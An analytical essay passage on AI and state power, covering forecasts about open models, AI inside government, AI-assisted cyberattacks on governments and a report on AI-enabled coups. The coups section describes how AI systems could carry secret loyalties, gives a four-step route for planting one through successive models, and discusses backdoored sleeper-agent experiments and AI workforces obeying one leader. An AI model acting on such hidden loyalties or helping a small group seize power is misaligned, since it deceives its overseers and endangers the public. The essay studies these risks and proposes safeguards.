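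- **2040s.** Many cities turn themselves into company towns. Checkpoints scan arriving cars for contraband, and sensors test waste water for engineered pathogens. Outside the secure zones, travellers risk meeting militias and drug cartels.

Other countries become police states, failed states or well-run open societies with strong digital governments, like Estonia. Strong states conquer their failed neighbours.

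The danger here is surveillance by many small authorities, whereas in the first essay it is a government that restores order by watching everyone. Hammond observes that people who dislike a private organisation's rules can leave. But in his version of the 2040s, few people without private security travel outside the cities, so the threat of leaving would do little to restrain the people who run these organisations.

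Ben Brooks also warns of feudalism, but he worries about closed models. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he argues that "digital feudalism" could result from keeping the best models closed, because users would depend on services they could not inspect, adapt or control. The two fears are compatible, since Brooks is worried about the companies that own the models, while Hammond is thinking mainly of the landlords, platforms and security firms that use them. Open models would make people less dependent on the model companies but would not help them much against a landlord who owns a walled city.

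Weak states may be especially exposed to the danger Brooks describes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies could cut such states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over tax or regulation. A government with a downloaded model would be harder to pressure this way. That is a serious argument for open release in the countries least able to police its misuse.

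### How the forecasts have done

Hammond dated many of his predictions, so readers can check some of them. For 2024 to 2027 he expected news organisations and Hollywood to lead the fight against AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the AI image company Midjourney in June 2025. The prediction was fairly safe, because Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he made it.

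He also expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and spread as intelligent malware, setting off a worldwide rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. That rush has not happened. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 interview, Hammond said that the American government limits chip exports and the Chinese government helps its leading companies build data centres. Both governments have sought more influence over computing, but through export rules and subsidies rather than nationalisation. In the same interview, he still expected AI agents to attack pipelines in the future.

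Hammond placed the first American regulation of frontier models between 2028 and 2031, but the government acted sooner. Headlines collected in *FP! Week In Review #38* (June 2026) report that the Trump administration had restricted an Anthropic model and had asked OpenAI to limit its next release.

Hammond also forecast that the gap between open and closed models would widen by 2028 to 2031. Larger training runs would favour rich companies, and the risk of regulation and lawsuits would drive the most ambitious open projects underground. He repeated the forecast in 2024 in *Ninety-five theses on AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the forecast a 75% chance of being right in his point-by-point response, *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*.

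So far the gap between open and closed models has not widened as they expected. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, calls it surprising that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. It also notes that open developers are very good at keeping up on well-established tests, so those tests may overstate their models' abilities. Another Interconnects essay, *What comes next with open models*, predicts that closed models will pull ahead in fields such as law and healthcare, where the training material is not on the public web. Hammond's forecast could still come true by 2031.

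In Hammond's argument, a small gap between open models and the frontier would bring dangerous capabilities to the public soon after developers first create them, leaving defenders little time to prepare. But it would also make open models a better check on monopoly.

### Bullock, Hammond and Krier on AI inside government

The 2023 essays say little about how AI would change a government from within. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) address that question in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor to examine how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. They take AGI to mean a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

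They expect AGI to change government at three levels: the single decision (micro), the agency (meso), and the process by which citizens tell the government what to do (macro).

| Level | What AGI would change | What a free society could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | AI agents make decisions that now need an official's judgement | Quicker, cheaper and more consistent decisions | Officials who can explain a decision and answer for it |
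| **Meso** | Central systems take over the work of many offices | Better coordination between agencies | Control by more than a handful of people |
| **Macro** | Software represents citizens' views to the government | Far more frequent public input | Input that nobody can easily manipulate |

Tax audits illustrate the first channel. The American tax authority audits many poor people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude automated system to handle. Bullock and colleagues think a more capable system could consider people's circumstances and also deal with the complicated returns of the rich.

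But better enforcement can be oppressive. Many laws are bearable only because officials do not enforce them every time. Human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall the software. If AI could spot every small offence, governments might punish people for things that everyone now overlooks.

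At the meso level, the paper draws on a distinction between officials who meet the public and use their own judgement, and "system-level" bureaucracies in which software makes most decisions. AGI could extend the second kind to complicated work that now needs people. Bullock and colleagues warn that unless someone builds in other sources of control, very few people will end up making the decisions. A government that relies on thousands of officials needs their cooperation, which gives them some power to refuse, and AI agents might remove that power.

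At the macro level, each citizen might have a "digital twin", a model of their preferences that could represent their views or even vote for them, including on matters they have no time to study. However, the twin might be inaccurate, and someone could tamper with it. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who let software make their political choices would lose something valuable by no longer taking part themselves.

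On the other side of the corridor, an absent Leviathan could result if citizens and private groups adopt AGI faster than the government. They could use it to create opaque financial structures or false identities. Billions of AI agents might produce more activity than officials could follow. Hostile groups could manipulate elections or coordinate insurgencies.

All three channels operate through government, so the paper explains the route to despotism in more detail than the route to disorder. It hardly discusses open-weight models, but it says that public safety may justify limits on who can use AGI's most powerful means of coordinating people. It compares these limits to controlled access in advanced biotechnology.

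Bullock and colleagues propose several remedies. Privacy-enhancing technologies would let an agency learn what it needs from a dataset without seeing all of it. Researchers would work on making AI decisions easier to explain. Human officials would keep authority over AI agents, and elected representatives would oversee both. Regulators would update competition law to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Governments would rehearse possible crises and try new arrangements on a small scale first. One existing model is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X whose code is public. It adds a note giving context to a post when users who normally disagree find the note helpful.

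These measures could help a government that wants to stay within the corridor, but most of them depend on the government to restrain itself, so they are weaker against one that does not want to. For example, Bullock and colleagues accept that the authorities would sometimes need a way around privacy technology, under well-defined rules, so its protection would depend on the courts that enforce those rules. A weak state would also struggle to find the staff for these measures. The paper's claims about AGI are predictions from theory and past technologies, and it does not test them with new data.

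### Do the historical examples support the argument?

The English Civil War is a weaker example than it looks. Hammond writes that controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643, but fighting had begun the year before. In 1641 Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that policed printing, and pamphlets multiplied afterwards. The king had therefore lost much of his political control before he lost control of the press. Print surely helped to spread the conflict, but disputes over religion, taxation and royal power might have led to war without it.

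Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. This fits Hammond's argument better than the collapse he describes, since even a rebel parliament tried to control a technology that had helped it. But licensing lapsed for good in 1695, by which time England had placed firm limits on its monarchs.

The attacks of 2001 show that a small group can provoke a large increase in surveillance, and that the new powers can outlive the emergency. But they are poor evidence about weak states, because the United States had one of the most capable governments in the world. Part of the increase was also reversed in 2015, when Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records after a public outcry. In the terms of the narrow corridor, society took almost fourteen years to catch up with part of what the state had done.

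The Arab Spring is closer to Hammond's case because it involved digital technology and governments of very different strength. Tunisia became a democracy for about a decade, the Egyptian army took power in 2013, and Libya fell into civil war. China tightened its controls without first suffering an uprising. The same technology preceded liberty, despotism or disorder, depending heavily on the institutions each country started with.

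### Is weak government a cause or a result?

Hammond argues that a weak, slow government fails to adapt to AI, and that AI then weakens it further. He compares Switzerland and Afghanistan to show why a state's starting point matters. Both countries are mountainous, with strong local loyalties and widely dispersed power. But he argues that Switzerland has a hidden order behind its decentralised institutions, while Afghanistan's weak state allowed the Taliban to impose order through repression.

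If the state's original weakness causes most of the damage, restricting open models will only delay it, and the government would have to use that time to become more capable. *Radical Optionality* (2026) similarly proposes that democratic governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

It is also unclear how a government too weak to catch people who misuse AI could become despotic and control everyone else. Hammond's answer is that AI would make control easier. The telegraph study supports this only in part, because it was about politicians watching their own officials, and a state that watches its citizens still needs loyal police to act on what it sees. A weak government might buy much of the capacity it lacks. In the 2025 interview, Hammond raised the possibility that a leading power could export technology that lets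 weaker states watch their citizens without respect for their rights.

A government can follow this route to despotism without open release, either by using a closed model for surveillance with the developer's agreement or by training its own. Open weights make this easier because no developer can withdraw them from a government that abuses them, but any cheap surveillance product would also make it easier.

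### Would disorder lead to a clampdown?

In his reply, Mowshowitz agrees with Hammond that giving everyone similarly powerful AI would force governments into much more oppressive measures, both to keep civilisation going and because the public would demand them. He expects universal surveillance, at least of electronic devices, to be the best available outcome in that case.

Hammond also gives a reason to regulate developers rather than users. A government that regulates how people use AI has to check what everyone is doing, which he thinks leads naturally to universal surveillance. If it tests a powerful model before release, most of the burden falls on the developer. Once the weights are public, it is too late for such a test. This is the strongest part of the case against maximal openness, because it does not depend on any historical parallel. The benefit depends on the tests being good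 and on the government not abusing its power over the few developers it supervises.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Hammond on some other points about openness. One of Hammond's theses is that restrictions on open models slow society's adaptation to AI. Mowshowitz thinks openness helps attackers much more than defenders. He also rejects the suggestion that open-source advocates will change their minds as models become more capable, and expects most of them to hold out until a catastrophe happens.

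A clampdown is only one possible response to disorder. People may also adapt, as with the lead underwear, or turn to private protection, as in Hammond's third essay. How often AI has actually helped people attack a government is a separate question, and Costa Rica's ransomware emergency is a better case to examine for that than seventeenth-century England.

Governments may also clamp down before any disorder starts. The American restrictions of June 2026 applied to closed models, and officials justified them on security grounds. The restrictions support Hammond's prediction that governments will react forcefully when they see AI as a threat. But they count against the idea that keeping models closed is enough to avoid such a reaction, especially as closed models are easier to restrict.

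### What Hammond has said since

Hammond has become more definite about some of this, writing in the theses that even in the best case, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, would probably cause state collapse or regime change. If he is right, restricting open release would not be enough to save existing institutions. He also called for deep reform of the civil service and government purchasing.

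In the interview, Hammond said that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable, without calling this good or bad. He said the remaining questions are what limits it will have and who will govern it. Daniel Barcay, one of the hosts, objected that people who treat technological change as a package deal may overlook their own ability to steer it. Hammond replied that human choices matter a great deal at certain moments, but that they depend on circumstances, as even a skilled surfer depends on a wave.

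Hammond wants stricter oversight of the leading AI developers. Elsewhere, he would remove many older regulations, because he thinks that rules for healthcare, finance and education will slow the adoption of AI more than any AI law. He also wants officials to have more freedom to experiment. He says that Congress sometimes has a day or two to read a bill of more than a thousand pages, and that AI could help its members find out what is in it.

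The hardest part is reforming the state without removing the restraints on it. Hammond had been hopeful about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that Elon Musk led for President Trump in 2025, because he thought only something detached from normal political constraints could bring dramatic change. By the time of the interview, he called it "a huge mixed bag". He praised its work on outdated computer systems, such as those that stopped health department staff from sharing files. He also described it as a tool for restoring the president's control over the bureaucracy. That control may help a president make the government more capable, but the same officials and procedures can obstruct both reform and abuse.

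## Costa Rica's ransomware emergency and AI-assisted attacks on governments since

Hammond expects governments that adapt slowly to AI to lose some of their ability to keep order. Attacks on government computers offer a way to check this, because officials usually have to admit when a public service stops working. In 2022, criminals shut down much of Costa Rica's government without advanced AI, so the case shows the damage weak defences allow before AI makes attacks easier.

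### Costa Rica, April to June 2022

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs often also copy the files and threaten to publish them. On 17 April 2022 Conti, a gang that reportedly operates from Russia, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other agencies. A second gang, Hive, attacked on 31 May. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from a NATO-affiliated research centre, counts 27 public institutions among the targets, including the science and labour ministries and the weather service.

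The first attack disabled the systems for filing taxes and clearing goods through customs. The second led the Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals, to shut down all its critical systems, so health officials could not open patients' records. More than 3,000 teachers went unpaid until the government agreed to advance their wages.

Conti demanded $20 million and Hive $5 million, but the government refused to pay. By mid-May the attackers had published almost 97% of the 672 gigabytes they had stolen, according to INCIBE's *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute.

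Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency at his first cabinet meeting, as The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* recounts. He also said the country was in a "state of war". The emergency let him hire outside security experts without waiting for the legislature's permission, according to teiss' *Costa Rica declares national emergency amid Conti cyberattacks*. Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain helped restore services. Costa Rica could not reach the gangs itself, but Europol and the German, Dutch and American authorities shut down one of them, Hive, in January 2023.

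The usual estimate of the damage is 2.4% of a year's GDP. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book (Vergara Cobos, 2024), takes this figure from a teaching case about the attack. It is based on a loss of about $30 million a day for 56 days, or roughly $1.6 billion. The daily figure is uncertain, since Costa Rica's foreign trade chamber estimated a loss of $125 million in the first 48 hours, about twice as much per day. Any such figure may also include sales that were only delayed, since many of the goods stuck at the border in April presumably reached their buyers later.

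Costa Rica is one of Latin America's most stable democracies, and is not a weak state in the way that Congo or Lebanon is. It changed presidents on schedule in the middle of the attack, but it lacked the capacity to protect its computers and restore them quickly. Richer countries have had the same trouble. In May 2021 ransomware stopped the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for six days, and the SolarWinds intruders spent months inside the networks of several American agencies before anyone noticed.

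### Mexico and the closed models

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that an unknown user of Anthropic's Claude had broken into Mexican government networks and stolen tax and voter data, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit published a technical report in April. By then it had concluded that a small group had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine federal and state agencies between December 2025 and mid-February, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

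Gambit says the group took 195 million identities and tax records, and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure must include duplicates, people who have died or others who do not live there. Gambit sells security services and has an interest in alarming figures, but Anthropic's response supports its basic account. The company investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026).

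Both models were closed, but that did not keep capable AI away from the attackers, and the developers' safeguards did not stop them before they had taken millions of records. Closed models therefore cannot be defended on the grounds that criminals are unable to use them.

The narrower argument that a closed model's developer can notice abuse and cut the user off still holds. In September 2025 Anthropic spotted a hacking campaign that it linked to the Chinese government, shut it down and warned the victims. The campaign had about 30 targets, including government agencies, and succeeded in only a few cases, according to The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*. Monitoring seems to have limited the harm in that campaign, but it helped Mexico much less.

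The Mexican case also bears on estimates of the marginal risk of open models. If attackers can already steal from a government with a closed model, an equally capable open model mainly adds freedom from monitoring and bans.

Anthropic could describe these intrusions because it can see how people use its service. When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer receives no such record, so investigators are less likely to learn that AI played a part. Counting known cases therefore would not show whether hosted or downloaded models help attackers more.

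### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX is a free program that automates much of the work of breaking into computer systems. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which organisations let someone attack their systems to find weak points. Malicious hackers were using it against organisations around the world by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The creator withdrew the program in October because of the abuse, but the code, like published model weights, could not be recalled once other people had copied it, and they are still passing on modified versions.

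ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user connects it to a closed or an open one. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, were the most common. These models are capable and cheap, and the FBI saw no sign of guardrails when users presented their requests as penetration testing.

This suggests that attackers favour models with weak controls when they can get them. The implications for open weights are less clear, because DeepSeek releases its weights but also runs its models as a service. Some of these attackers may have been customers of DeepSeek or another host, which could have cut them off. A closed model with equally lax rules would have suited them just as well.

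Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks that autumn:

- **European Commission.** It detected an attack on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. The EU's computer security team reportedly found that the attackers were using ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).
- **Canada.** The foreign ministry discovered on 25 November that someone had breached its system for issuing export permits. Officials blamed attackers with AI-enabled tools but did not identify them.
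- **United Kingdom.** An attack forced some services of the welfare and pensions department offline in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had made it possible, as WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports.
- **United States.** On 4 December The New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to breach systems at several agencies, including the FBI. China denies it. Investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything especially sensitive, and the FBI's public alert did not connect ARTEX to these breaches, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.

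These are some of the most capable governments in the world, so weak institutions cannot be the whole explanation. Capacity still matters, because ARTEX typically tries known but unpatched flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Canadian officials likewise said that many of the underlying weaknesses were familiar and that AI mainly gave defenders less time to respond. A government with enough skilled staff can fix many of these flaws before an attacker arrives, and AI makes delay riskier.

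A strong state can also reduce its own capacity. Job cuts have depleted CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and it has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

### Armed groups and cheap drones

There is less evidence that AI is helping armed groups weaken states by force. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* predicts that small groups in places such as Yemen and Pakistan will use cheap AI-guided drones to strike infrastructure far from where they operate. Like Hammond, it predicts that stronger states will respond by monitoring civilian life.

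But the essay's two main examples, both from June 2025, are Israel's attack on Iranian air defences and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers. Governments planned both operations, and both depended on smuggling drones deep into enemy territory. They show that cheap drones can get past a powerful state's defences, but a militia without an intelligence service might not be able to do the same.

### Measuring how exposed a state is

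The Global Cybersecurity Index, which a United Nations agency compiles, scores countries out of 100 on their laws, technical measures, organisations, training and international cooperation. In 2024 the median score was 94 for high-income countries, 66 for upper-middle-income countries, 63 for lower-middle-income countries and 45 for low-income countries.

Vergara Cobos compares figures like these with a database of publicly known cyber incidents. Between 2014 and 2023, average yearly incidents roughly tripled in countries that started with low scores and doubled in those that started with high ones. In a separate analysis of 85 countries, politically stable countries had about 81% fewer incidents than less stable ones, after adjusting for factors such as income and internet use. Countries with moderate corruption had 76% fewer than highly corrupt ones.

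These results fit the claim that weak institutions are exposed, but they do not prove it. The analysis of 85 countries used data from 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and disclosed incidents worldwide rose by about 80%. War can both make a country unstable and bring cyberattacks.

However, about 70% of disclosed incidents hit high-income countries. Rich countries have more online that is worth attacking, and many have stricter disclosure rules. Over 40% of incidents probably never become public. The harm from each attack may be a better guide to weakness than the number of attacks, and estimates Vergara Cobos cites suggest that the average disclosed incident does more damage in developing countries.

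The index can mislead. Mexico scored above the median for protection, yet its government spent less than $1 per person on cybersecurity, while the American and Canadian governments each spent more than $30. Ecuador's score rose by over 60 points between 2020 and 2024, but in 2023 an attack on its electoral system kept most voters abroad from voting online.

A second measure, the National Cyber Security Index's *Costa Rica* (2026), ranked the country 71st in October 2026, with 63.33 points out of 100. Since the attack, Costa Rica has adopted a national strategy with an action plan and put a ministry in charge of cybersecurity, and it gets full marks for each. It gets none for regular coordination between agencies, because the index found no official body that does this. The index works as a checklist, so scores and performance can differ. For example, a country earns three points for having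 at least one graduate degree in cybersecurity, however few people take it. The score is evidence that Costa Rica has begun to build capacity, but it does not measure how long the tax system would be down if another gang attacked.

### Losing control or recovering?

| Government | What happened | AI tools | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costa Rica, 2022** | Ransomware attacks on 27 institutions | No advanced AI | Effects lasted about ten weeks |
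| **Mexico, 2025–26** | Theft of records from nine agencies | Closed models | Nobody can take back the stolen records |
| **European Commission, 2026** | Attack on several applications | ARTEX, reportedly | Most applications returned within four weeks |
| **Canada, 2026** | Breach of the export-permit system | Type not disclosed | Service returned in three days |

The recovery times are not directly comparable, because Canada took its system offline to protect it, whereas Costa Rica's finance ministry had lost the use of its files. But all four governments kept governing, and the three that lost services restored most or all of them. The governments lost money, data and public trust, but the attacks did not threaten their hold on power.

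These attacks also did not produce the clampdown that Hammond predicts. Costa Rica's president gained emergency powers, but he needed them to hire experts rather than to watch citizens. Canada warned that it might take websites offline while it repaired them, and Burnham called for international safeguards. But the attacks of autumn 2026 are only weeks old, and governments may still respond more harshly.

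Costa Rica recovered partly with help from its allies, which may be harder to get when many governments need it at once. In November 2026 the United States, which had helped Costa Rica, was dealing with breaches of its own. Private help was also scarce. Khaama Press' *Canada Detects AI-Assisted Cyberattacks, Warns of Website* reports that some of the 16 technology, security and insurance companies Reuters surveyed said requests for help with attacks had tripled, though others saw little change in the number of serious incidents. A small country attacked that month would have had to compete with much richer ones for the same experts.

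## The "AI-Enabled Coups" report: how a small group could seize a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let someone who already holds power, such as a head of state, a senior official or the chief executive of an AI company, take over a country with hardly any human supporters, even in an established democracy. The hackers who attacked Costa Rica and Mexico, by contrast, came from outside government, and neither country came close to a change of regime. Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the problems very capable AI could bring, published the report in April 2025.

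### Why a coup has always needed other people

Bullock and colleagues worry that AI agents would remove officials' power to refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to soldiers and workers. They think that even dictators depend on these groups, and that this dependence naturally spreads power through society. In the terms of the narrow corridor, it gives society some power over the state even where elections and courts have failed.

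Very few people are needed to start a coup. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that they have already won and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if the rest prefer the old government, as long as the rest do not know how many others agree with them.

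Governing after a coup takes far more people than carrying one out. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ruled.

AI could replace many of the people a ruler now needs. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI systems and robots could replace officials and workers who go on strike. A ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup. This would require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that many researchers and company leaders considered such AI plausible within five or ten years.

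"AI-Enabled Coups" also estimates how many AI workers one company could run. By 2030 the largest company might have enough chips for about 10^23 calculations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used its computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and 10 billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13) workers. The estimate is very rough, but even 1 million workers would be an enormous staff for one person to command.

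### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues use "singular loyalty" to describe an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival rushes to deploy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots would carry out some illegal orders.

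Armies are used to equipment that cannot judge whether an order is legal. A tank does not need to, as long as its crew can refuse. Davidson told AXRP that current law might allow robot soldiers that simply follow the commander-in-chief. A better rule is hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may disagree about what the law requires.

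An AI system with a "secret loyalty" resembles a spy. It appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else. A company chief could spread such a loyalty in four steps:

1. The chief replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems.
2. The chief orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.
3. That model helps to develop its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
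4. The army buys weapons that one of the successors controls. They pass every test, then obey the chief when the order comes.

The second step is the hardest because other people or models might detect it. After that, the systems doing the development would help hide the loyalty.

Anthropic researchers have trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this was only a loose analogue of a secret loyalty, and that testers would probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Detection may depend on how much access testers have. In another experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

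The third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control much stronger AI than anyone else has. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them. A small lead could also grow quickly once AI does the research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated.

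Safety rules can leave fewer people with access to the strongest models. If a model is too dangerous for the public, and then for most employees, the chief executive may still demand unrestricted use of it. Automation also narrows access, because employees who no longer do the research have less reason to use the strongest models.

### A head of state, an official and a company chief

| | AI loyal to one person | Hidden loyalty | Exclusive access |
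|---|---|---|---|
| **Head of state** | Military robots obey the president, even when an order is illegal | A government AI project secretly builds systems that serve the president | The president uses the best AI to win elections and prosecute opponents |
| **Official** | AI researchers answer only to the director of a government project | The director has them build a hidden loyalty into military systems | Officers hack the army's AI adviser, which tells everyone that a coup has already succeeded |
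| **Company chief** | AI systems replace engineers who might have objected | The company's models pass a loyalty to its chief on to military systems | The chief keeps the strongest models in-house and uses them to build weapons |

In the report's longest scenario, an imagined official named Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project in 2030. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, so he has these systems build a hidden loyalty into every new one. Outside testers cannot find it, because no other organisation is as advanced. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. He starts out trying to prevent misuse, which fits Davidson and colleagues' view that someone who seizes power will most plausibly have begun with much smaller aims.

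A head of state might not need robots to take control. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office, and the checks on presidential power disappeared over the next decade or two. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and a leader could also use it to enforce every neglected rule against opponents. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity, as happens in some oil-rich states. Both changes would push a country out of the narrow corridor towards despotism.

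In the company scenario, a firm automates all its own work, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. This scenario also requires a weak or slow state. Davidson and colleagues point out that a complex competition case can take years, while the company might need only months to pull far ahead.

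"AI-Enabled Coups" does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is, and makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. The scenarios show how someone could seize power if the technology arrives, so they only weakly support the report's conclusion that the risk is "alarmingly high".

### Safeguards, and who would have to adopt them

| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it | Main risk it addresses |
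|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Developers; governments can require it | Loyalty to one person |
| Divide command of military AI among several people | Governments and armed forces | Loyalty to one person |
| Let outside auditors inspect models, training data and code | Developers | Hidden loyalty |
| Use AI from several independent developers to build military systems | Governments | Hidden loyalty |
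| Secure models against the company's own executives | Developers | Hidden loyalty and exclusive access |
| Share strong capabilities with staff, auditors and legislators | Developers | Exclusive access |
| Hire technical experts for both the executive and the legislature | Governments | Exclusive access |

Davidson and colleagues also want independent researchers to draft rules, improve detection methods and build agreement that no small group should be able to seize power.

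Inside a company, different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people could later check whether anyone had altered it. It would log how staff use the strongest systems, because requests that look innocent individually may form a suspicious pattern.

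Many of these safeguards need the consent of the people they restrain. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove some of them, but they expect others to survive, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a government cannot rewrite on its own. They also think many leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so modest obstacles could prevent most attempts. The argument about contracts is the weaker of the two, because a government can put heavy pressure on a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models in 2026.

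### What shared control can achieve

Several of the safeguards require more than one person or body to approve a dangerous use of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a single controller has a 1% chance each year of abusing a system to seize power. The chance of at least one abuse in 50 years is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Now suppose two bodies, such as a court and a legislative committee, must both consent. If each independently has the same 1% chance of being willing in a given year, the chance that both are willing that year is 0.01% (0.01 × 0.01). Over 50 years the risk is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%.

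Almost all of that improvement depends on the two bodies being independent of each other. In the table, the first body's chance stays at 1% a year, and only how often the second would go along with it changes.

| When the first body is willing, the second agrees | Yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| **1% of the time (independent)** | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| **10% of the time** | 0.1% | 4.9% |
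| **50% of the time** | 0.5% | 22% |
| **Always** | 1% | 39% |

The bodies could lose their independence if one president appointed the members of both, or if an emergency frightened both into agreeing. They could also take advice from the same AI system, and a hidden loyalty in that system could then sway both. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn that an army buying weapons from several contractors gains little protection if they all rely on one developer's AI.

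Requiring two consents also blocks more legitimate uses. If each body wrongly blocked 5% of them, the two together would block nearly 10%, which an army at war might not accept.

The risk also depends on whether the two bodies must decide together or can each act alone. If either could abuse the system alone and neither could stop the other, the risk over 50 years would rise to about 63%. Giving more people access to AI therefore reduces this danger only if they can use it to restrain one another.

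### One Western project or several

In 2024 a US congressional commission called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, considers whether Western countries should merge their AGI development into one project.

The case for merging rests mainly on safety and security. Competing companies may neglect safety to stay ahead, whereas a single project would have no Western rival. It could pool the available chips and perhaps gain a longer lead over China, which would give it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Government-level security could also make its weights harder for terrorists to steal.

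Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these benefits would be as large as they look. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could limit the worst racing. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights. They also see no reason in principle why the American government couldn't help several companies protect themselves.

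The report's main argument for having several AI projects is that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would face less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

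They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stress that they are very uncertain. They could be wrong if keeping model weights safe required a single project, if regulation failed to control racing, or if China could not respond quickly. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in return for less racing.

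In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a single project from ignoring any rules against abuse once it was powerful enough. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly serves the public only as long as somebody enforces the policy. This is a strong argument for having several projects, but companies can also evade a weak regulator. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that both arrangements depend heavily on the American government doing its job well. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either matters more than the number of projects.

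Some designs combine the two. A single project could do the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt and sell the models. Or several developers could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A third option is to require the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model. This would limit its lead without giving the weights to everyone.

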